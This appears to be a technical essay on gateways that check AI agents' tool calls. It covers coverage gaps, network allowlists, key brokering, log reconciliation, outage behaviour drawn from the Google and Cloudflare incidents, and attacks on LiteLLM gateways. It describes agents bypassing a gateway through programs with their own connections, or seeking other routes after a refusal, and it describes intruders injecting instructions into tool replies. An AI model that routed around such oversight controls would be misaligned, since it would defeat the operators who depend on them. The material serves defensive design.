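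A sequence of individually permitted actions can cause harm even without an attacker. Podala Narasimha describes an agent that makes an outage worse by repeatedly restarting a service when the fault is in a database elsewhere. A limit on how often an agent may change the same service would stop the loop even if the cause were unknown, but it would also stop the occasional repair that needs one more attempt.

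Finally, one call can contain many actions. If the retailer gives its agent a tool for running programs, the agent might send a program that refunds 300 orders. The gateway receives a single call containing the text of the program. If the program sends its refund requests through the gateway, the gateway can check all 300. If the program has its own connection to the payment system, the gateway can check only the original call. An AI monitor could read the program in that call, but it may not be able to tell which orders will be refunded, because that can depend on data the program fetches while running.

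Two designs give the gateway more to judge. Podala Narasimha recommends showing the approver the exact arguments and the result of a trial run, and making the approval valid only for that call and for a limited time. This works only for tools that can simulate a change. GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) describes agents that can read from a code repository but can only propose changes to it. Once the agent finishes, a series of checks examines all its proposed changes and can, for example, limit a run to three pull requests. Checking the changes together makes it easier to catch steps that are harmful in combination. But no change takes effect while the agent is working, so a refund agent built this way could not tell a waiting customer that the money was on its way.

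### The end-to-end argument

Saltzer, Reed and Clark (1984) argue in *End-to-End Arguments in System Design* that some functions can be complete and correct only with the knowledge of the applications at the two ends, so the communication system between them cannot provide those functions by itself.

The main example in "End-to-End Arguments in System Design" is copying a file from one computer to another. The network can check that each piece arrives unchanged, but the file may also be damaged on a disk, in memory, or by a bug in the copying program. The reliable solution is for the receiving computer to read the finished copy back from its disk, compute a checksum (a short number derived from the contents), and compare it with the original's. The application would need this check even if the network were perfect.

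Saltzer and colleagues also describe a failure in a network gateway at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The network checked data on every hop between gateways, so programmers assumed that their files were safe. These checks worked as intended, but nothing protected the data while it was inside a gateway, and one faulty gateway swapped a pair of bytes about once in every million bytes. Many of an operating system's source files passed through it repeatedly. Some were corrupted, and their owners had to compare them with old printouts by hand.

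In the refund example, the relevant knowledge is also at the ends. The customer knows whether the lamp was broken, and the shop's records show whether someone has already refunded it. Suppose the agent gets no answer to its refund request and sends a new one. The paper points out that the network cannot recognise a request repeated by an application as a duplicate, because the two messages look different. A gateway cannot recognise it either unless it knows that the shop allows only one refund for this lamp. The gateway's log may also show that it forwarded the refund request, but only the payment system can confirm that the money moved.

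A gateway that misses some actions can still be worth having if it makes failures rarer. The paper makes this argument about incomplete checks inside a network. If a network loses one message in 100, a file of 100 messages arrives whole only 37% of the time. If the network loses only one in 10,000, the figure rises to 99%. The final check is still necessary but rarely fails. The paper recommends making the network as reliable as it can be with little effort, without aiming for perfection.

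The case for a partial check is stronger for agents than for files. A computer can easily resend a damaged file, but the retailer may not recover a wrong refund and cannot recall an email. Stopping 72% of harmful actions beforehand prevents losses that a later check could only discover. An agent influenced by a prompt injection also can't be relied on to check itself, whereas both computers in the file example are set up to produce an accurate copy. Rickard recounts in *The End-to-End Principle in System Design* that Clark returned to the subject in 2000, after the internet had filled with users, such as spammers, who did not care about others' interests. Even the 1984 paper accepts that a network might encrypt all traffic automatically so that a misbehaving program could not expose information, which is close to a gateway's purpose.

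The checks at the ends are still needed. A retailer that turned off its payment system's fraud checks because it had bought a gateway would repeat the programmers' mistake.

### Denying network access by default

The most direct way to improve coverage is to block every network connection from the agent's environment except those on a short list. The agent can then connect to its AI model and the gateway, but not directly to the payment system. The block applies to any program the agent runs, whether or not it uses MCP.

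*Stop Means Stop* (2026) explains why the operating system should enforce the block. If developers have to add a check around each tool, any tool they forget goes unchecked, but a rule in the operating system still applies to it. The rule covers emails, payments and software releases because these have to cross the network to take effect. It doesn't cover actions that take effect through shared files or shared memory on the same machine, which need separate restrictions.

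The block also has to apply where the connections start. The firewall for GitHub's Copilot agent covers programs that the agent starts through its command line, but not MCP servers or the steps that prepare its environment. According to OpenAI's developer guide, some tool connections start in the customer's environment and others start from OpenAI's own service. A firewall in the customer's environment can control only the first kind.

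How much usefulness an agent loses depends on how predictable its work is. The refund agent needs only a few destinations, so it loses almost nothing. An agent that researches suppliers on the open web would lose most of its value because it cannot list its destinations in advance.

Coding agents fall in between, because they often need to download other people's software. According to OpenAI's *Agent internet access*, the company's cloud coding agent has no internet access by default after setup. Customers can allow particular sites, though finding the right ones "might take some trial and error". OpenAI offers a list of about 70 domains for common software. In the thread *Codex cloud agent unable to install pnpm dependencies* on OpenAI's user forum, one user reported that none of their JavaScript projects had worked, and another had to skip part of the installation. These anecdotes date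 from before customers could change the setting, but they show how a strict default can disrupt ordinary work.

Setup also takes effort. NVIDIA's agent sandbox, OpenShell, comes with a list of permitted connections. According to NVIDIA's *Default Policy Reference*, Anthropic's Claude Code works with this list immediately, but OpenAI's Codex cannot reach its own model until someone writes a new list. Sites also change their IP addresses, so the firewall has to recognise them by name. Podala Narasimha found that Amazon's standard network rules for one widely used platform can't do this. Microsoft's can, but only as a paid extra that may slow down above roughly 1,000 requests a second for each unit of running software.

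Every site on the list of permitted sites is a possible route for harm. For instance, the connection to the AI model has to stay open, so any sensitive data the agent reads may leave the company that way. InfoQ's *Anthropic Details How It Contains Claude Across Web, Code, and Cowork* (2026) reports that failures along permitted network paths were among the reasons Anthropic revised its designs. Adding sites to the list makes the agent more useful but the firewall less effective. GitHub makes the list easier to maintain by adding a warning to the agent's pull request whenever the firewall blocks a request. The warning includes the address and the command that tried to reach it, so someone can permit the sites the work needs.

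### Keeping keys at the gateway

Credential brokering protects services even if the agent can reach them. An agent that contacts the payment system directly, without the key, gets an error. Fishner argues that an agent therefore gains nothing by going around such a gateway, but this is true only for services that require a key, and only once the organisation has withdrawn every older key the agent could find. Credential brokering doesn't stop the agent from deleting local files or sending data to a public website, so it complements the network block but can't replace it.

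GitHub runs its agents in a closed-off container with no keys. A gateway in a separate container holds the keys for tools, and another service holds the key for the AI model. GitHub calls the result a "fundamental trade-off between security and utility", because coding agents need compilers, scripts and other files from the machine they run on, and some of those files may contain secrets. Rebuilding everything inside the container would have duplicated existing work and required more network access. GitHub instead lets the agent read most of the machine's files and hides selected folders, so the agent can read anything in a folder that someone forgets to hide.

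Tools that read a key from the developer's own machine stop working until someone adapts them. GitHub's *MCP Gateway Specification* requires every locally run MCP server to be in a container, so a developer who used to start a small tool with one command now has to package it before the agent can use it through the gateway. If only one person uses a tool, and only twice a year, the agent will probably do without it.

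### Comparing the gateway's log with the tools' own logs

Most of the important tools keep their own records, such as a payment system's list of refunds or an email service's list of sent messages. An organisation can regularly compare these records with the gateway's log. A refund that appears in the payment records but not in the gateway's log bypassed the gateway.

This also lets the retailer measure the gateway's coverage. Suppose the payment system recorded 1,000 refunds by agents last month, and 940 of them appear in the gateway's log. The gateway covered 94% of refunds, and someone should examine the other 60. Coverage of harmful refunds may differ from 94%, but 60 refunds are a much shorter list to search than 1,000. Entries that appear only in the gateway's log should also be checked, since they may be refunds that customers never received.

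Log comparison resembles the bank audits that Saltzer and colleagues describe. Banks audit their accounts as a matter of policy and law, and the audits find both human mistakes, such as a withdrawal from the wrong account, and software faults. Because the audit will find the rare software fault anyway, the bank may not need expensive software that rules out such faults completely.

An organisation can search its network logs for tools it didn't know about. A Cloudflare tutorial shows how to find MCP traffic in the logs of the company's web-filtering service and separate approved connections from those to unapproved, or "shadow", servers. The search can't find MCP servers that run on an employee's own machine and send nothing over the network. GitHub records activity at the firewall, the model connection, the gateway and the tools. It also logs some sensitive actions inside the agent's container,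 which covers part of what network logs miss.

Comparing logs barely reduces the agent's usefulness, because it blocks no actions. It does take staff time and constrain how the organisation sets up its accounts. If agents and employees share one payment login, the retailer can't tell whether an unmatched refund came from an agent or from someone at the service desk. AuthZed warns that shared credentials hide which person was behind an action. Each agent therefore needs its own identity, which the gateway has to pass on to the tool. Matching is easy if the tool also stores the gateway's reference number for each call. Otherwise, staff have to match entries by time and amount, and two $40 refunds in the same minute are easy to confuse.

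The comparison also comes too late to prevent the first harmful action. If the retailer compares its logs every night, an agent may issue wrong refunds for a day before anyone notices. But the record of an unmatched refund usually shows which credential the agent used, so the retailer can withdraw that credential and put the payment system's new key behind the gateway.

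## What happens when the gateway stops working

When a shared gateway fails, every agent behind it either stops or carries on unchecked. Running several copies of the gateway protects against a broken machine but not against a bad rule that reaches every copy. Central checking systems at Google and Cloudflare failed in roughly this way in 2025. An outage can also leave a payment half finished and cut staff off from the controls they would use to stop an agent.

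### Availability in series

A tool call through a gateway succeeds only if both the gateway and the tool are working. If they fail independently, the availability of the pair is

A = A_gateway × A_tool

If a tool works 99.9% of the time and the gateway in front of it works 99.99% of the time, the tool is available through the gateway 99.89% of the time. The tool alone would be down for about 8 hours 46 minutes a year, and the gateway adds about 53 minutes. The gateway's downtime counts only once, even if a task uses several tools. The refund agent needs the order system, the payment system and email. If each works 99.9% of the time, all three are available 99.70% of the time without the gateway and 99.69% with it.

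These averages don't show whether agents lose their connections at the same time. If 100 agents each lost their own connection for 53 minutes a year at random moments, service desk staff would rarely have to take over more than one agent's work at a time. If all 100 share a gateway, the total downtime is the same, but they all lose their connection at once, and staff have to take over the work of all 100.

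The gateway works only when everything it depends on works. Suppose the gateway program, the identity service, the store of rules and the store of credentials each work 99.99% of the time. All four are working at once 99.96% of the time. If every call also needs a response from an AI monitor that works 99.9% of the time, the figure falls to 99.86%, or about 12 hours of downtime a year. PayPal's model gateway avoids some of these dependencies. It verifies some identity tokens itself instead of calling the service that issued them, and it keeps a copy of the organisation chart in case the staff directory is unavailable.

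### Why copies help less than expected

The usual remedy is to run a second copy of the gateway. If each copy is down 0.1% of the time and the two fail independently, both are down at the same time only 0.0001% of the time. This cuts yearly downtime from nearly nine hours to about 32 seconds.

In practice, some failures disable both copies together. If q is the share of time that one copy is down, and β (beta) is the share of its failures that come from a common cause, then both are down for about

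βq + ((1 − β)q)²

of the time. With q at 0.1% and β at 10%, this is about 0.01%, so the pair is available 99.99% of the time and down for about 53 minutes a year. That is 100 times as much downtime as the calculation for independent copies predicts. Almost all of it comes from the first term, which doesn't shrink as the number of copies grows. A third copy would save about 25 seconds a year, while halving β would save about 26 minutes.

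An organisation can only guess at β, even though it knows how many copies it runs. Nobody seems to have published a detailed account of a large outage at an agent tool gateway, so the best evidence about common causes comes from other systems that check requests centrally.

### Google Cloud, 12 June 2025

Google Cloud's Service Control checks whether each request to Google's APIs has permission and is within the customer's usage quota, much as a policy engine checks tool calls. Ventrata's notice *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025) reproduces Google's incident report on a Google Cloud outage that disrupted Ventrata's checkout and payments.

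On 29 May 2025 Google added new quota checks to Service Control. Engineers released the code one region at a time, which normally reveals faults before they spread. But the faulty part of the code ran only when a certain kind of policy change arrived, and none arrived during the release. The code couldn't handle missing values, and Google had not included a setting to turn it on gradually. Google had, however, included a "red-button" switch to turn the new checks off.

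At about 10:45 a.m. Pacific time on 12 June, a policy change put unintended blank fields into Service Control's database. Google manages quotas globally, so the database copied the change to every region within seconds. In each region Service Control read the blank fields, crashed, restarted and crashed again.

Google's engineers were working on the problem within two minutes and knew the cause within ten. The red button, a bypass Google had prepared in advance, was ready to roll out after about 25 minutes, and the rollout was complete within 40. Applying the bypass took half an hour after the engineers knew the cause.

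Smaller regions recovered first. In us-central1, one of the larger regions, the restarting copies of Service Control all queried the same database at once and overloaded it. Google had to restart them more slowly and send some traffic to other databases. The region took up to 2 hours 40 minutes to recover. According to ITPro's *Google pins weekend outage on "unexercised" feature*, the knock-on effects lasted about seven hours and hit companies including OpenAI, Shopify and Cloudflare.

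The same fault looked different from place to place. The network-monitoring company ThousandEyes found in its *Google Cloud Outage Analysis* (2025) that identical requests could time out, return a server error or come back as refused. Crashed copies of Service Control gave no answer, while others apparently read the blank fields as a lack of permission. Spotify received a steady stream of these false refusals.

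When the gateway fails, an agent's next step depends on the error it receives. It may try again after a timeout, but after a refusal it may conclude that it lacks permission and look for another way to reach its goal.

### Cloudflare, 18 November 2025

Cloudflare's network sits between websites and their visitors, and its proxy inspects each request. One module in the proxy scores how likely a request is to come from a bot. A file lists the traits the module's model should consider, and Cloudflare sends a new version of this file to its whole network every few minutes to keep up with new attacks.

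Cloudflare (2025) traced the outage to a change in database permissions, which caused the query that builds the file to return duplicate rows. The proxy reserves memory for up to 200 traits and normally uses about 60. The new file had more than 200, and the newer version of the proxy crashed instead of rejecting it. From about 11:20 UTC, visitors to many websites saw an error page. According to ThousandEyes, the affected services included X, OpenAI and Anthropic.

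Some customers were on an older version of the proxy, which kept running but gave every request a bot score of zero. Customers with rules that blocked bots would have turned away large numbers of real visitors, while customers who didn't use the scores saw no effect. An AI monitor at a gateway could fail in the same way. If it gave every refund the same score, the gateway would appear to be working while it blocked or approved all of them, depending on the score.

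The cause was hard to find. Cloudflare was updating its database gradually, so each new file could be good or bad depending on which part of the database had produced it. The network kept recovering and failing again, which made engineers suspect an attack. Their suspicion grew when Cloudflare's status page, which another company hosts, went down at the same time by coincidence.

At 13:05, engineers reduced the damage by moving a data store and a login product onto the older proxy. By 14:30, more than three hours after the outage began, they had replaced the bad file worldwide. The last services recovered at 17:06.

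### How shared data defeated spare regions

Google and Cloudflare both ran copies of the failed system in many places, but the bad data soon reached every copy. Such failures belong entirely to the common-cause term in the formula above, so extra regions would not have helped.

Both companies had good reasons to send data quickly, and so does a gateway operator. If someone steals the refund agent's key, the retailer wants every copy of the gateway to reject it immediately. A new rule about refund amounts is less urgent and can go to one copy first. But urgent changes can be faulty too. On 5 December 2025, Cloudflare had another outage, lasting about 25 minutes, after it changed its configuration to protect customers from a newly discovered vulnerability.

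In May 2026 Cloudflare reported that it now releases most configuration changes in stages and reverses them automatically if the network's health declines. The work to introduce these safeguards itself caused an outage. *Cloudflare outage on February 20, 2026* (Tuber and Trumic, 2026) describes a new automatic task that was meant to remove only customer address ranges waiting for deletion. The task sent its request with an empty value, which the receiving program interpreted as all address ranges. Because the task removed ranges one at a time, an engineer was able to stop it after it had removed about 1,100 of 4,306. Restoring everything took until six hours after the outage began, partly because the task had also deleted some customers' settings.

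Both this outage and Google's involved blank values. A gateway has a similar problem when a profile's list of permitted tools is empty, because the program could read the empty list as permitting no tools or every tool. The safest response is probably to reject the profile and keep the previous version.

PayPal's gateway works this way when a set of rules fails to load. If a set loads correctly but contains a mistake, such as a rule that denies every refund, the gateway cannot detect it. All copies of the gateway use the same rules, so the mistake would reach all of them unless a log-only trial or a small pilot revealed it first.

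A restart can make matters worse, because a copy of PayPal's gateway does not serve requests if the first set of rules it loads after starting is invalid. If operators restarted every copy while the current rules were faulty, they might turn a failed update into a full outage.

### Failing open or closed

When a check is broken, the gateway can let calls through (fail open) or stop them (fail closed). Let p be the probability that unchecked calls during the outage cause harm the gateway would have prevented. If H is the size of that harm and C is the cost of the work that would otherwise stop, failing closed is better when

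p × H > C

Suppose that an hour without its agents costs the retailer $2,000 in delayed refunds and staff time, and that an hour of unchecked agent actions has a 1% chance of causing a $50,000 loss. Failing open then has an expected loss of $500 an hour, so it is cheaper than failing closed. Failing closed becomes cheaper once the chance of the loss exceeds 4%, which is $2,000 divided by $50,000.

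This result changes if an attacker can cause the outage. If one outage in ten is caused by someone who then exploits it, p rises to about 11% and the expected loss to about $5,450. Failing open can also raise p, because attackers who learn of it have a reason to bring the gateway down. Doing so may not be difficult. The US National Security Agency's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026) warns that floods of prompts, malformed inputs or tasks that keep creating further tasks can exhaust MCP servers, and that such an attack can be hard to distinguish from legitimate heavy use. Failing closed removes the incentive to cause an outage in order to exploit it, but it gives anyone who only wants to cause disruption a way to stop every agent.

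H and C differ greatly between actions. An unchecked order lookup can do little harm, so the retailer might let lookups continue but stop refunds. An agent that repairs the company's website may be most valuable during an outage, so the company would lose more by stopping it then.

Some gateways cannot fail open when they are completely down. If the gateway holds the only key to the payment system, or if the network lets agents connect to nothing else, calls stop regardless of policy. These measures also prevent agents from bypassing the gateway, and an organisation that adopts them is choosing to fail closed. It can still decide what happens when one part, such as the monitor or the log, breaks while the rest of the gateway is running.

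A third option is to keep running on old information. Cloudflare now uses the last good configuration where it can, which it calls "fail stale", and fails open or closed only if no good configuration exists. Its bot scoring then fails open, because Cloudflare considers an unscored visitor much better than an unreachable website.

Old rules are riskier when they grant permissions that the organisation has since withdrawn. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which six security agencies from five countries wrote together, warns that an attacker can exploit a stale "allow" decision. One compromise is to set an age limit on the rules. For example, the gateway might use old rules for an hour and then refuse refunds until it receives new ones.

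The six agencies recommend that agents stop and refer uncertain cases to a person by default, and also that they keep some functions working when others fail. They ask for centralised points that decide on each action, but also for overlapping controls that avoid single points of failure. An organisation can do both only if other controls, such as the payment system's own limits, still work when the central point fails.

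### PayPal's rules for each component

Sasidharan and colleagues give the most detailed published account of these choices. For each component of PayPal's model gateway, the team asked what would happen to a request if that component broke.

| What fails | What the gateway does |
|---|---|
| The control service, which makes the decisions | Rejects the request |
| The evaluation of an access rule | Denies access |
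| The evaluation of a spending rule | Denies the request if the rule is in force, or only logs the error in log-only mode |
| A scan for sensitive data | Does not send the request |
| The model list or rules, at startup | Refuses to start |
| An update to the rules | Keeps the last good version |
| The metrics service | Lets traffic continue |
| The client's connection, partway through a reply | Still writes the usage record |

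Access and data protection fail closed because, as Sasidharan and colleagues put it, a rule that silently stops being enforced during an outage "is not a rule". Measurement fails open so that a broken dashboard cannot stop the company's work. A tool gateway's log, however, might need to fail closed. If auditors must be able to trace every refund, the gateway should hold refunds until it can record them.

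After the June outage, Google planned to change Service Control so that a failed check no longer blocks requests, the opposite of PayPal's conclusion about spending limits. This makes sense for a quota, since the worst result is usually that some customers use too much for an hour. But the same rule for permissions could give strangers access to private data.

PayPal reports 99.999% availability for its gateway as of September 2026, or about five minutes of downtime a year. Putting such a gateway in front of a tool that works 99.9% of the time would lower availability only to 99.899%. A central gateway therefore need not be fragile, even if, like PayPal's, it handles millions of requests a day and fails closed on access.

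PayPal's availability figure is its own indicator of "availability to business", and the paper gives it as a historical figure for one point in time. It is weak evidence about rare disasters. At that rate, an outage as long as the 40 minutes Google took to apply its bypass would use up nearly eight years of downtime. If a shared fault strikes once a decade on average, a single year's record has about a 90% chance of not including one. PayPal's gateway runs in several regions, but all of them are on Google's cloud, and in June 2025 one fault affected Google's regions together.

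PayPal's gateway can sometimes send a failed model request to a second endpoint, but a retailer's tool gateway usually has only one payment system to call.

Planned maintenance is a more ordinary cause of interruption, and PayPal's evidence is stronger here. Its gateway carries customers' voice calls, which can last 30 minutes. Before PayPal shuts down a copy of the proxy, it stops sending that copy new connections and waits up to an hour for existing calls to end. The team has installed new versions more than ten times with more than 2,000 calls in progress, without dropping any. A tool gateway could protect long-running agent tasks the same way.

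### Slow gateways and repeated requests

A slow gateway can cause more trouble than a failed one, because calls to a failed gateway usually return an error quickly, while a slow one keeps agents waiting. The average number of calls in progress equals the rate at which calls arrive multiplied by the time each one takes. At 100 calls a second and 10 milliseconds per call, one call is in progress on average. If each call takes 30 seconds, 3,000 are in progress, and each occupies memory and a connection. Delay also climbs steeply as the gateway nears its capacity, so a small slowdown can cause further slowdown.

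Automatic health checks may miss a slow copy of the gateway. A check that tests only whether the program is running will pass, and traffic will keep going to that copy. Diagnostic tools can also add to the delay. During the November outage, Cloudflare's debugging systems used so much processing power adding details to every error that responses slowed down.

A deadline limits the waiting, but missing it can prompt the agent's software to send the request again. If a share f of attempts fails and the software retries up to r times, the average number of attempts per call is

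1 + f + f² + … + f^r

When half of all attempts fail and the software retries up to three times, the gateway receives nearly twice its normal load. Retries in different programs multiply, so if the agent's software, the gateway and the payment connector each make up to three attempts, a single refund request can turn into 27.

The model is another source of repeated requests, because it may respond to an error message by calling the tool again or trying a different one. The Australian Signals Directorate describes a scenario in which a small fault leads several agents to keep replanning and handing tasks to each other until the extra tool calls strain the whole system.

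The standard defence is randomised exponential backoff. Each program waits longer after every failure, for instance about one second, then two, then four, and adds a random amount so that programs don't all retry at the same time. Service Control lacked this, which is why its restarting copies overloaded the database in us-central1. At Cloudflare, a backlog of login attempts and retries overwhelmed the customer dashboard from 14:40 to 15:30, after engineers had fixed the original fault. PayPal's gateway retries only once when it switches to another endpoint, and only if the connection failed or the service reported that it was unavailable.

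That rule is safe for a request to a model, where a duplicate uses some extra tokens, but it may not be safe for a refund, because the connection can fail after the payment system has paid.

### Sessions that tie an agent to one copy

A second copy of the gateway helps only if it can take over the first one's work. Under the November 2025 version of MCP, a session identifier tied each client to the copy that issued it, and the copies usually shared a store of session data (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

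The shared store lets another copy continue the session, but it is also a new component that can fail. Barrera and Hughberg, in *The Reality and Performance of MCP Traffic Routing with Envoy AI Gateway*, explain why their open-source gateway avoids one: "If that store fails, all traffic stops." It instead puts an encrypted description of the session inside the identifier, so any copy can read it and continue. This adds tens of milliseconds per new session with the default encryption settings, or 1 to 2 milliseconds with weaker ones.

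The version of MCP released in July 2026 removes sessions from the protocol. According to the project's list of changes (Model Context Protocol, 2026), each request now carries the information that the two sides used to exchange at the start of a session, so any copy of a server can answer any request. A tool that needs to remember something between calls returns a handle, such as a shopping basket number, which the agent includes in later calls.

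The same applies when a tool needs an answer from the user before it can finish. The server sends its question with a record of the work so far, and the agent's software returns the answer and the record. If the first copy of the server fails while the user is deciding which card to refund, another copy can use the record to complete the call.

The new version does not remove all such ties. If a handle refers to a browser window held in one machine's memory, the window is lost if that machine fails. Developers also have to rewrite software that relied on session identifiers, and some gateways still use the older version.

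A gateway may need to remember earlier actions to enforce its rules. To limit the refunds in one session, for example, it must keep a running total. If another copy of the gateway took over without that total, it would start from zero, and the session's refunds could reach twice the limit. Nothing would look broken, because the new copy would still be applying the rule as written.

### Tasks that stop halfway

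Suppose the gateway forwards a $40 refund request, the payment system pays it, and the gateway crashes before passing the reply to the agent. The agent receives an error. The customer has the money, but the order record still shows the refund as outstanding, and the agent hasn't sent the confirmation email.

If the gateway crashes while handling a payment to a customer, the agent cannot tell whether the gateway had already forwarded the request. If the agent repeats the request, it may pay twice, and if it doesn't, the customer may never get the money.

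The current version of MCP gives an agent little help in recovering a missed reply. Earlier versions let the agent's software reconnect and collect it. The July 2026 version dropped this feature, so the software has to send a new request, and the new identifier doesn't mark it as a repeat. Model Context Protocol's *Streamable HTTP* (2026), which sets the rules for these connections, also requires a server to treat a closed reply stream as a cancellation. The server should then stop work as soon as practical and must not send anything further about the request. The cancellation doesn't reverse a refund that the server has already issued, and the agent gets no further message about it.

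The remedy is to make the action idempotent, so that repeating it has no further effect. The agent could include a reference such as "order 1234, refund 1" in the request, and the payment system would refuse to pay the same reference twice. The reference has to stay the same when the agent tries again, so ordinary software should generate it from the order, because a model might invent a new one each time. According to NSA's guidance, MCP does not enforce idempotency, and developers may implement it badly or overlook it.

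MCP has an optional extension called Tasks for long-running work. The server replies with a handle for the task, and the agent's software uses it to check later whether the task has finished. If the gateway crashes after the handle arrives, the agent can still find out what happened. If it crashes earlier, the agent has no handle and can't look for the task in a list, because the redesigned extension no longer offers a way to list existing tasks.

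The number of actions left in doubt is usually small. If the retailer's agents issue two refunds a second and each takes 1.5 seconds, about three are in progress when the gateway stops. But a gateway that keeps crashing and restarting, as Service Control did, can leave a few more in doubt each time. Staff can find them by comparing the gateway's log with the payment system's, if the gateway's log survived.

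PayPal's gateway used to hold usage records in memory before sending them on, and it lost some without warning when the queue filled up, a copy of the gateway shut down, or a client disconnected early. The gateway now writes the records to its own log every few seconds, even for connections that are still open, so a crash can lose only the last few seconds of records. Even that loss matters for a refund, so the gateway should save a record before it forwards the payment.

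Longer tasks also need a record of which steps are complete. Without one, an agent that stops at step 60 of 200 might start again from the beginning and resend the emails and payments from the first 59 steps. When the gateway returns, the agent should first check the state of each system it was changing. It may also need a new approval, since circumstances may have changed since a person gave the original one.

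### Losing the means to stop agents

Staff would often stop a misbehaving agent at the gateway, by withdrawing its key or changing its rules. If the gateway is down and fails closed, the agent's calls through it stop, but the agent can still run code on its own machine or use other routes it has. If the gateway fails open, letting calls through unchecked, withdrawing the agent's gateway key may have no effect.

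Sometimes a gateway's controls fail while traffic continues. During the November outage, people already logged in through Cloudflare's login product kept their access, but changes to its settings failed or spread very slowly. Most customers also couldn't log in to the dashboard, because its login page relied on a Cloudflare bot check that was down too. A customer who wanted to cut off someone's access during the outage might have had to wait.

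When a gateway fails, the people repairing it can lose their tools too. Google's first public report came about an hour after the crashes began because its status page depended on the systems that had failed. Some customers ran their own monitoring on Google Cloud and lost it at the same time. Cloudflare protects its internal systems with its own products, so an outage of its network can block the engineers who need to fix it. Before 2026, only a handful of its staff had emergency access, and that access covered few tools. Cloudflare has since built backup access to 18 important services, and more than 200 people practised using it on 7 April 2026.

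The Australian Signals Directorate recommends that people be able to interrupt an agent while it is working. To do this during an outage, they need at least one way to stop the agent that doesn't depend on the gateway. The retailer could cancel the refund credential at the payment system, shut down the machines its agents run on, or withdraw their access to the AI model. Staff need logins for these controls that don't pass through the gateway or its identity service. An intruder could misuse these logins, so the retailer should give them to few people and record every use. It could test these controls by turning the gateway off for ten minutes on a quiet morning and asking the person on duty to stop the refund agent.

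## Why a gateway attracts attackers

An attacker who takes over a gateway gains control of the agents, the keys to every system behind the gateway, and often a record of what the agents have done. In 2026 attackers broke into working gateways and used AI agents to search the internet for more gateways. Keeping keys at a gateway can still be safer than copying them to every laptop, but a break-in does far less damage if each key has few permissions and expires soon.

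### What an intruder gains

Attackers usually target a gateway mainly for the keys it holds. *When AI infrastructure becomes the target* (Gund and Maniath, 2026) describes a break-in that Microsoft investigated at a company running LiteLLM, a widely used open-source gateway. Such a gateway may hold keys for AI models, its own master key, records of the keys it has issued to users, database logins and the rules for each group of users. If it also handles tools, it may hold keys to payments, email and code.

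An intruder can also change what the gateway does. When the refund agent requests $40, the intruder could forward a request for $4,000 instead, delete the rule that would have blocked the larger refund, or record an approval that no manager gave. Tool replies also pass through the gateway, so the intruder could add instructions to them and influence every connected agent at once.

So far, known intruders have mostly wanted computing power. The security company Darktrace investigated a case in which an attacker reached a server running a LiteLLM gateway connected to Amazon's AI models and used it to mine cryptocurrency. Vijayan, in *AI gateways offer attackers the keys to the kingdom*, points out that the same attacker could have manipulated the company's AI workflows or moved deeper into its cloud systems. Jason Soroko of the security vendor Sectigo called such a gateway "a control point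 for AI operations" (SiliconANGLE, 2026). The theft of keys and computing power is well documented. There seems to be no published case of an intruder using a gateway to approve a fraudulent payment, though the way gateways work makes this possible.

### A stolen agent key compared with a stolen gateway

Suppose the refund agent's gateway key lets it look up orders, email customers, and issue refunds below $500 each, up to $2,000 a day. The coding and payroll agents use the same gateway.

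| | Thief has the refund agent's key | Intruder controls the gateway |
|---|---|---|
| Refunds | Up to $2,000 a day | Whatever the payment system itself allows |
| Other systems | Orders and customer email | Also payroll, code and everything else behind the gateway |
| Rules | Still apply | The intruder can change them |
| Log | Records the thief's calls under the agent's name | The intruder may be able to read and alter it |
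| Ending the access | Withdraw one key | Rebuild the gateway and replace every key it held |

If the retailer takes three days to notice the stolen agent key, it loses at most $6,000 in refunds, plus whatever the thief does with the customer data. The loss from a stolen gateway has no similar maximum, because the gateway was what enforced the limits.

Replacing the keys after a break-in at the gateway is also much more work. Staff have to replace the payment key at the payment system, the email key at the email service, and so on, while every agent waits. The ability to withdraw a key in one place is among the best reasons to have a gateway, but staff can do this only for keys that the gateway issues.

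An intruder who can only call tools through the gateway may never see the keys, but one who can run programs on the gateway's machine can probably get all of them.

### The privacy cost of recording everything

A gateway that records every call in full collects much more data than it needs to enforce its rules. Applying a refund limit requires an amount and an identity, but the full traffic also contains customers' names, addresses and complaints, and a complaint may mention an illness or a death in the family. The coding agent's traffic may include passwords that someone left in a file.

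The log also contains information about employees. Sasidharan and colleagues explain that PayPal's model gateway is designed to record each request so that it can be traced to the person or application behind it. This helps with billing and investigations, but if a similar log stored full messages, a manager could read what each employee had asked an AI model, including questions about health or about looking for another job. Employees who know this have another reason to avoid the gateway.

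The log can be exposed even without an intruder, because administrators and auditors can read it, a court may demand it, and every backup is another copy to protect. If the gateway belongs to an outside company, the retailer also depends on that company to keep its promises. iMagazine's *Badacz wysłał 2 miliony pułapek w promptach AI* (2026) reports an experiment in which the security researcher HD Moore planted 2 million traps in prompts to AI services. Moore found hacked providers, stolen Amazon cloud keys, and data that had travelled from the US to China even though the requests were flagged for no data retention.

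### Three LiteLLM cases in 2026

LiteLLM gives applications one interface to more than 100 AI providers and also connects agents to tools through MCP. Shriki (2026) reports in *Off Guard* that Wiz, a cloud security company owned by Google, finds LiteLLM in about a third of cloud environments. Some organisations run it as a gateway, while others only have it installed as a package that developers can use in their own programs.

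The first attack, in March, began when a group called TeamPCP compromised Trivy, a program that scans software for security problems. LiteLLM's automated build system installed the compromised scanner, and the attackers used it to insert malicious code into LiteLLM versions 1.82.7 and 1.82.8. Those versions were available for about 40 minutes and exposed cloud keys, AI provider keys and credentials for publishing software.

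The security company CloudSEK estimated that the attack affected 2,500 organisations and more than 430,000 automated build pipelines. According to SC Media's *LiteLLM supply chain attack impacted over 2,500 organizations* (2026), CloudSEK described these figures as reconstructed exposure that needs independent verification. They estimate how many could have lost credentials, whether or not they did.

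The next case, in September, was a flaw in the gateway program. LiteLLM's MCP endpoint, the address where agents connect to tools, had its own login code, which accepted both LiteLLM's own keys and logins meant for outside services such as GitHub. If a login failed LiteLLM's check, the code treated it as one for an outside service and let the request through without confirming this, so strangers could open a session with no valid key.

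The damage depended on how the operator had set up the gateway. LiteLLM has a setting that makes a tool server available to every user, and its documentation recommends the setting for low-risk tools such as calendars. An intruder could call every tool on a server with that setting, including any that queried a database.

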